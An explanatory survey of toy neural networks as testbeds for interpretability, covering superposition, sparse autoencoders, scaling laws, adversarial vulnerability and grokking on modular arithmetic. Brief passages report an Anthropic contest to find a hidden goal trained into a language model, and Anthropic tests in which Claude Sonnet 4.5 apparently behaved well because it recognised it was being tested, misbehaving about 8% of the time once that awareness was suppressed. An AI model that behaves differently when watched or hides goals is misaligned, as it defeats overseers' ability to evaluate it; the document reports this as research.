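# Tiny neural networks as cheap testbeds for AI safety and interpretability questions

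## How a tiny-network study works and what it costs

A tiny network, or toy model, is a neural network that researchers build to isolate one question about how neural networks work. It is small enough to train in minutes on ordinary hardware, and some have fewer than a hundred adjustable numbers. The researchers create the training data themselves, so they know the right answer before training starts. AI safety researchers use tiny networks because the systems that worry them, frontier models (the most capable large models of their time), have billions of adjustable numbers, and there are no known answers to check findings against.

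A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results together with constants called biases, and passes the sums through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the intermediate results for a given input are its activations, and a single position in a layer is a neuron. The parameters start out random. A training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one (the loss), adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this thousands of times or more. This produces a network that can do the task, but no explanation of how it does it.

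Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that explanation from the weights and activations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its aim as identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms behind a network's behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a group of components that carry out one job together. Researchers can inspect every number, but Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody knows what the numbers mean. If a researcher claims that some direction in a large model represents "this text is in French", there is also no list of the model's true features to check the claim against. For a tiny network, the researcher has such a list, called the ground truth, because they wrote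 it.

Researchers use "toy model" loosely, and two related kinds of work differ in what the researcher knows. Small language models learn from real text. Pythia-14M, for example, has 14 million parameters, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine copies, each with a different random start, through 154 saved stages of training. Such models are cheap, but nobody has a list of the features of English. Other researchers train a large model to misbehave. In a contest that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, an Anthropic group taught a language model a hidden goal and let teams compete to find it. The group knew the goal but not how the network stored it.

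### The steps

A study starts with a question, preferably one that people already have about bigger networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) began with the polysemantic neurons of large models, which respond to several unrelated features. One proposed cause was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, but nobody had shown unambiguously that a trained network does this. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. The danger at this step is picking a question because it is easy. In a self-review attached to his first write-up of the grokking project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says he chose well partly by accident,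 and that using a small model on a clean task made the network unusually easy to interpret.

Next the researcher strips the question down. Elhage and colleagues imagined a list x of n feature values that a network must squeeze into m hidden dimensions and then reconstruct:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With n = 20 and m = 5, W has 5 × 20 = 100 weights and b has 20 biases, so the network has 120 parameters. The network uses the same weights to compress the input into h and to reconstruct it, so it is clear which direction in h belongs to which feature.

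A tiny-network study can simplify too much. Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, but the task didn't need it, and the trained networks avoided its effect. When that layer had a bias, for instance, the network ended up with every neuron in the positive range, where a ReLU does nothing. They considered this a significant weakness of the design and switched to the task of computing absolute values, which this kind of network cannot do without its ReLU.

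The next step is to generate the data. In the superposition model, each feature is zero with a fixed probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The grokking study used modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

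Synthetic data tends to be unrealistic. Elhage and colleagues admit that their choice of a uniform distribution was arbitrary. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) go further, objecting that natural data has structure at many scales, with categories inside categories, and that the usual synthetic data sets have none. They propose a generator, based on the physics of percolation, that produces hierarchical data whose hidden variables the researcher still knows.

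One trained network may be a fluke of its starting weights, so researchers train many copies from different random seeds, the numbers that fix those starting weights. Very small networks can need this badly, because they are hard to optimise. Elhage and colleagues found two hidden dimensions much harder to train than three. For one experiment, with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks per setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. For another they trained ten per point, threw out the worst and averaged the others. Keeping the best of 1,000 tells us which arrangement is optimal. It does not tell us what training usually produces, and for that one has to look at the other 999. (In this case, they say, the typical solutions were often similar to the best.)

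Training twice with the same seed can still produce different networks. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, includes a rerun of the modulus-113 experiment with the same configuration, seed and data as an earlier run. The earlier network used five wave frequencies to do its arithmetic, and the new one used four. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding, because graphics chips add numbers in an order that varies between sessions, and the tiny differences grew over 40,000 training steps. Variation between networks can also affect whether they work on new inputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found that small networks learned two different ways to sort, only one of which worked on longer lists. A researcher who examined a single network might have described the wrong algorithm.

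Once the networks are trained, the researcher reads the weights. For the 120-parameter network, this can mean looking at WᵀW, a 20-by-20 table. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much one feature, when active, leaks into the output for another. This leakage is called interference, and the off-diagonal entries are zero in a network that keeps its features apart. Larger tables need to be transformed before a pattern shows, and the wrong transformation hides it. 575-lab plotted the number representations of its modular-addition network with principal component analysis, a standard way of flattening data to two dimensions. The plots looked the same for the untrained network, the network that had only memorised, and the network with perfect accuracy. Projecting the representations one frequency at a time showed clean circles in the finished network.

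A pattern in the weights only suggests what the network does, so researchers next test the idea by intervening on the network. Nanda and colleagues had concluded that their network turns addition into rotation around a circle, at a handful of frequencies. Accuracy fell to chance when they deleted those frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies instead. They also replaced the network's final outputs with the formula from their explanation, and the loss on test examples fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. An intervention can still mislead if it covers too few inputs, but this network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all.

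The last step, and the one most often skimped, is to say what the result predicts for larger networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns they had seen. A prediction should be able to fail, and Nanda gives an example in a comment published with their paper. A network trained on Othello games seemed to store the board in a form that no linear readout could recover, which counted against the idea that features are directions. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, suggested that people had been looking for the wrong features. Nanda then found that the network did store the board linearly, but as "my colour" and "opponent's colour" rather than the black and white that earlier work had looked for.

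A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Ziming Liu takes this criticism seriously in the guide *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026) and recommends interpolation, which means changing either the network or the data in small steps from toy to real. One of Liu's students had reproduced a puzzling behaviour of an image generator in a toy model with two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu advised keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, one per category. Other studies take larger steps, such as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which goes from a network of 104,000 parameters to a language model of 71 million with the same explanation of how copies trained from different seeds differ.

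### What it costs

These experiments need very little computing. Each of the 1,000 networks in the experiment with ten features had 60 parameters, or 60,000 in total. A web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, has a "Train Model" button for the version with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Modular addition needs more computing. The dimensions that 575-lab lists imply about 226,000 weights, and the modulus-113 run takes about 21 minutes on an L4, a single data-centre graphics chip, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. Five seeds would take under two hours on the L4. The last 25,000 of the 40,000 passes through the data changed nothing in the representation, so much of that time is wasted.

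Low cost makes replication easy, and *Toy Models of Superposition* was replicated unusually often. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI each reproduced core results, as did people working on their own, including Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student. Elhage and colleagues had invited their comments, so the replicators were not strangers, but they wrote their own code from the description in a draft. Sachan found that the results changed with the choice of activation function, and McGrath solved the smallest case exactly and found a type of solution that the original team had missed. Later, a lone blogger, keltin13 (2024), set out to reproduce every plot in the paper in a code companion to it. These replications make it unlikely that the core results come from a bug or a quirk in one laboratory's code, but they are not evidence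 about whether larger networks behave the same way.

Studying a tiny network can still take a lot of researcher time. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field was understanding a single trained network "even if this takes a lot of time and a lot of effort". The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, says the largest network it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*. AI agents may reduce this time, since they can now design and run interpretability experiments themselves, but their work is hard to check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six published analyses and warns that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems. For example, an agent may recall the published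 answer without working it out, a possibility raised in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). This problem doesn't arise with a freshly trained tiny network, because there is no published answer to recall.

### Advice for researchers with little computing power

Tiny networks let researchers without a cluster go from an idea to a plot in a few hours. Beginners can start with Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which most months provide a small trained network to reverse-engineer and a starter notebook. Tiny networks also make it easier to check whether a result holds across training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a circuit found in one model should not be trusted until it has been found in models trained from several random seeds. That check is impossible for most large models because, as *Toward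 a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) concedes, their developers have not released extra seeds or intermediate checkpoints. With a tiny network, researchers can produce as many of both as the question needs.

Nanda's own advice has changed. In 2022 he encouraged newcomers to study small language models, and trained and released twelve of them, with one to four layers. He hoped they would reveal circuits that recur in large models, as had happened with induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence. He and his colleagues had found these in two-layer models and then in every model they looked at. He also thought small models would teach people how to reverse-engineer. By September 2025 he was telling newcomers not to work on toy models of algorithmic tasks, including the kind in his own grokking work. He argued that the field had learned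 that such networks are sometimes interpretable, and that they were too artificial for deeper insights to carry over. He now suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then doing throwaway projects of one to five days, mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. His team has made a similar shift towards "proxy tasks", Nanda's term in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones.

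That kind of work is also cheap, and a free notebook service is enough to start on. Prompting needs no access to the weights. Probing means fitting a simple classifier to a model's activations to see whether they contain a particular piece of information. Steering means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the behaviour changes. One of Nanda's exercises is to run 32 happy and 32 sad prompts through a small language model, subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other, and add the difference back in while the model generates text.

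A small budget is no longer much of a reason to choose a tiny network. Someone who wants to study refusal or deception is better off downloading a model that refuses or deceives. A better reason is that researchers can know the correct answer in advance, which is especially useful for testing interpretability tools. *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, a set of teaching exercises, has students apply a sparse autoencoder to a toy model with five known features. The autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many rarely active features, and students can check whether it finds all five. On a large model, they could not count the features it missed. Anthropic has ample computing power, but it returned to its toy model in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability journal, while trying to separate weights that perform useful computation from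 those that only reflect interference.

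## The superposition model and what it predicted about language models

Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron represented one feature. Some neurons in image classifiers come close, responding only to curves or to dog heads. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A typical neuron in these models is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, so knowing that it is active tells a researcher little. For safety reasons, Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features, because without one it is hard to argue that, say, no feature for deception influences a particular decision.

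They proposed superposition as the explanation. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction even when features outnumber neurons, and each neuron then helps represent many features. Because the directions overlap slightly, features can interfere with one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, two overlapping features will seldom be active together, and the interference may be small.

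### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the model shows when sharing is worth it. The network is the one from the previous section, h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs

A simple case has two features, one hidden dimension and zero bias, so W is a pair of numbers. Each feature is active with probability q (the density, 1 − S), and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1.

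One option is to drop feature 2, with W = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average loss is Iq/3.

The other option is to store the two as opposites, with W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only feature 1 is active, the first output is correct, and the second would be negative, but the ReLU makes it zero, which is also correct. The same holds if only feature 2 is active. Errors occur only when both are active, which has probability q². With values of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, the network outputs 0.4 and 0, so both outputs are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers is 1/6, so the total loss is (1 + I)q²/6.

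Superposition therefore gives a lower loss when q is below 2I/(1 + I). If the features are equally important and each is active a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.033 when one is dropped and 0.0033 when both are stored. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, superposition gives a lower loss when q is below about 0.18.

Without the ReLU, the opposite arrangement has a loss of (1 + I)q/3, which is more than the loss from dropping feature 2 at any density. Each feature causes an error in the other's output whenever it is active, so making features rarer reduces both losses by the same factor and never favours sharing. This is why a linear network keeps only the m most important features, much as principal component analysis does. The ReLU removes the errors that a single active feature would cause, leaving only the much rarer errors that occur when both features are active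 at once.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with features that are either on or off. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half. So the network may still represent a feature even if a linear probe for it scores badly.

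Tom McGrath found a third solution, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two features for each. With equal importances, the same arithmetic gives a loss of q/3 − q²/4, which is lower than the loss with opposite weights when q exceeds 4/7. The comparison above therefore holds for rare features, which are the ones the hypothesis is about.

### What the larger versions did

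Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the two-feature case while varying density and the second feature's importance. As the calculation predicts, the networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Most of the switches between these outcomes were abrupt, and the team called them phase changes, by analogy with water freezing. McGrath solved the bias-free case and showed that one of the transitions is gradual, which explains a blurry patch in the team's diagram.

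When all 20 features were always active, a network with five dimensions kept only the five most important. When the features were active less often, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features were the first to overlap.

The strangest result came from 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature got:

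Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. As features became rarer, the scores clustered at particular fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, rather than falling smoothly. These are the scores for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), triangles (three in two), pairs and pentagons (five in two). The networks had divided their 30 dimensions into small blocks at right angles to each other, with a regular shape in each. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. The team thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of the model.

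Superposition also made the networks easier to attack. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network fail. If features overlap, an attacker can corrupt one output by slightly changing every feature that interferes with it simultaneously. With the change limited to a tenth of the average input's size, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

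Besides superposition, polysemantic neurons and the geometry, the team also forecast whether two other findings would hold in real networks. They thought the link between superposition and adversarial examples would perhaps carry over. They were as unsure about the learning dynamics, the sudden jumps in training as features moved from one geometric arrangement to another, as they were about the geometry. The forecast has held up well so far, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot between its parts.

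### Superposition and scaling laws

The last layer of a language model has a direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand, but it has at most a few thousand dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this to derive a numerical prediction about scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

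Researchers gave the features in the 2022 model unequal frequencies and used weight decay, a training setting, to control how much superposition formed. With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss was then the combined frequency of the dropped features, so the way loss fell with size depended on the data. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. In a network of width m, the squared overlap between well-spread directions averages about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this part of the loss. It did so in the tiny networks for a wide range of data.

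Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the last layer did fall roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the power of 1 predicted from the tiny networks. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

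That is close for so simple a model, but many mechanisms can produce an exponent near 1. An earlier toy model, which the paper cites, also predicts loss proportional to 1/width, because parameters doing the same job average out their noise, although that model mainly applies to networks with spare capacity. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls in a similar way. They also treat tokens as the features, so they provide little evidence about the abstract concepts in the middle of a network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is not yet established, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

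In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from network size to training time. Without superposition, their tiny networks learned features one after another, at a rate that depended on the data. With superposition, they learned all features in parallel, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time regardless of the data. In one setting, the exponent on training time rose from a predicted 0.09 to about 1. The researchers have shown this only in toy models, and their theory does not yet explain why the exponent is 1.

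Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed in 2022. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Other researchers have found that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The prediction that polysemantic neurons would be common in real networks was safe, because the superposition model was meant to explain them in the first place. It is less clear how many of them superposition accounts for.

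### Adversarial attacks and geometry

The 2022 team was hesitant about the adversarial link because good explanations not involving superposition already existed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, making features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Vulnerability dipped strikingly where the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. They then trained networks on attacked inputs, the usual way to make them robust, and superposition fell. Interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

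In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the classifier's activations and found that the activations of robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They could think of no explanation other than less superposition, but that doesn't rule one out.

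Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a linear network that must represent many classes in a narrow layer. To turn class j into class k, the attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two class directions. Attacks found by a standard search matched this almost exactly, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical. That match was largely to be expected, because in a linear network the search follows nearly that direction whatever the geometry. Their result on transfer is more informative. An attack made for one network often works on another, which is hard to explain if vulnerabilities are accidents of training. In the toy networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5%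 to 98% as the two networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same signatures in image classifiers that they had built with a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it. The 2022 forecast was qualified with "perhaps", which still seems about right. Both studies used image classifiers, so extending their findings to language models relies on analogy.

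The prediction of regular shapes has held up less well, as the team feared. The shapes depend on details of the toy model. A version with a different loss function forms one large block where the original forms small polygons and polyhedra, and correlated features produce clusters and rings, some of which resemble structures that researchers have reported in language models. According to Shi and colleagues, language models also represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so even the idea of one direction per feature is incomplete. A more general finding from 2022 has held up better, namely that which features tend to occur together determines which directions end up close. The sudden jumps in training remain an open question. Chen and colleagues' networks could not have shown them, because their feature directions were fixed before training.

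### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, a natural next step is to remove it. Elhage and colleagues did this in their toy networks by penalising activity in the hidden layer. This raised the loss, and they expected the increase to be large in a language model. The alternative was to train the model as usual and work out its feature directions afterwards.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried this first on artificial data. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they mixed known features into a smaller number of dimensions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. This kind of network expands the activations into a much longer list of numbers and then reconstructs them from that list. Its loss penalizes each number in proportion to its size, which pushes the network to reconstruct each input from only a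 few nonzero numbers. The directions it learned were almost identical to the true features. A first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

Larger attempts followed quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reported success on language models, and Anthropic had by then applied the method to a single-layer model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery or security holes in code, and strengthening these features changed the model's output accordingly.

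This is a remarkable record for a method first tested on made-up data. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, present the path from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as one for the field to repeat. But the list of features was far from complete. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

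The usual scores also cannot establish that the features are the network's own. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for trained language models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Shi and colleagues cite a related finding that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several measures. Templeton and colleagues' experiments in changing the model's output are better evidence because they test what a feature does.

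Even with a perfect list of features, a researcher would still need to work out which connections between them are useful computation. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features overlap, so do their connections, and some of the connections a researcher finds will be by-products of this overlap, which they call interference weights. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they could tell the two kinds apart by deleting each weight and checking whether the loss got worse. When they trained a second network from a different seed, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in its one-layer language model, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

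Researchers cannot simply ignore the small weights, because useful and interfering weights overlapped in size in the language model. They also cannot test each weight separately in a large model, since ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues think this difficulty may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model and not just its behaviour on single examples, though they describe their note as very preliminary.

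In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a more practical setback, explaining why the company's interpretability team had cut back work on sparse autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on them. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model.

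The team's other example came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or signs of planning ahead. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset of examples instead.

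These failures are weak evidence against superposition. An autoencoder must infer a whole list of features from activations alone. It is trained to reconstruct those activations accurately from few entries, which different lists can do equally well. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which autoencoders recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. The Conjecture team built its artificial data from sparse combinations of separate features, so the data suited the method. The experiment was a fair test of whether the method can work, but it did not test how closely a language model resembles such data or whether the recovered features would be useful for any particular job. The method that performed best on Sonnet 4.5 also relies on concepts being directions in activation space, as does the superposition hypothesis.

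The plan that motivated the work in 2022, to rule out a dangerous computation by listing every feature, is in more trouble. It requires the superposition hypothesis to be true and a tool that misses almost nothing, but Google DeepMind says the autoencoders' reconstruction error "shows no signs of going away".

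## Grokking and modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a small network can learn to answer unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples, when more training usually helps little. They gave networks part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and had them fill in the rest. In the best-known run, the network saw half the table and got nearly all of it right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

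The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings, although the best-known run didn't use it.

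Nanda and colleagues investigated what happened inside the network during the delay before it generalised. They used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. Its attention layer moves information between positions in the input, and an ordinary layer of neurons then processes the result. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 steps.

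### How the network adds

The network places the numbers around a circle. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles A and B, it uses identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network gets the remainder for free. It then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer c. Leaving aside the weight it gives each frequency, the score is

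score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the sum is 7, which is one full turn past 2, so the answer 2 scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 are a fifth of a turn away and score 0.309. The answers 0 and 4 are two fifths of a turn away and score −0.809.

One frequency is enough here, but the margin is small. With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer are only 1/113 of a turn away and score 0.9985, while the right answer scores 1. A small error anywhere in the network could erase that gap of about 0.0015. A higher frequency gives a different wrong answer the same score. With k = 14, the immediate neighbours are farther away, but an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, which is almost a full turn, so it also scores 0.9985.

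Every frequency has near misses like this, but they fall on different answers, so adding several frequencies widens the right answer's lead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

A weighted version of this formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

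### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while accuracy on unseen examples stays flat. The restricted loss measures how well the new algorithm works by itself, and they computed it after deleting everything from the outputs except the five frequencies. To measure how well the network can do from memory, they deleted only those frequencies and computed the loss on the training examples, which is called the excluded loss.

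Training had three phases. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised the training examples. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so it was getting its answers without the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the circuit for the new algorithm and relying less and less on memory, while giving the same answers on the training examples. In the cleanup phase, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Test loss dropped suddenly only in this phase.

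So the jump came after the network had built most of the mechanism behind it. This matters for AI safety because it suggests that a capability could build up for a long time before any test detects it. But the progress measures don't provide early warning, because they rely on knowing the finished algorithm, which someone watching a new network would not have. Nanda told AXRP that he had tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that the account of what happened during training "just fell out". The measures also apply to only one task, and the team says it cannot predict when the jump will come.

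### Rival explanations

Other networks learn the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm above the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can help with. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still represented the numbers as points on circles, but it computed the sum differently.

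It took the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, or which slice of the pizza. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The weakness is that pairs on opposite sides of the circle all average to the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 do this, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The score therefore has an extra factor:

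|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, and the Clock has no such factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles compensates for this weakness. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

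A researcher who looked only at the circles would have concluded that both networks were Clocks. Not all networks form clear circles, either. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different widths and attention strengths. Among those with perfect accuracy, only 34% of one-layer networks had clearly circular number representations, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers left most of the other solutions for later work.

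A similar disagreement arose about group operations, which are rules for combining two things in a way that can always be undone. Examples are modular addition and doing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a general algorithm, which Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*. In this algorithm, the network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of a candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal. The total is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal of a rotation adds up to twice the cosine of its angle, so the Clock is a special case.

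Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and described circuits based on cosets instead. One example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first object to third place. Power and colleagues had already plotted the output weights of a network trained on shuffles of five objects and found that they clustered by coset. That fits the coset account, but the clusters only show how the network groups its answers, so they don't establish how it computes them.

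Earlier studies reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies at once, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that these studies had missed the pattern because they analyzed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers is the same as adding the exponents, so a network can use the Clock on the exponents.

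Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, on multiplication modulo 113. None of the 512 neurons concentrated on a single frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 did with the numbers ordered by exponent. Four frequencies also stood out in the number representations under that ordering. About 80% of the seeds produced this mechanism. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that multiplication is relabelled addition in the 2022 paper that started the subject. Nobody knows the right relabelling for most of what a language model does, so a researcher who finds no pattern there may be using the wrong labels.

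Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measured how much of the energy in the number representations lay in the five strongest frequencies, for addition modulo 97. It was 98.5% for a transformer and about 75% for two simpler networks without attention. They suggest that attention favours a cleaner solution. This comparison needs care, however, because they analysed one trained network of each kind, and one of the transformer's five frequencies was zero, which is a constant and doesn't distinguish one number from another.

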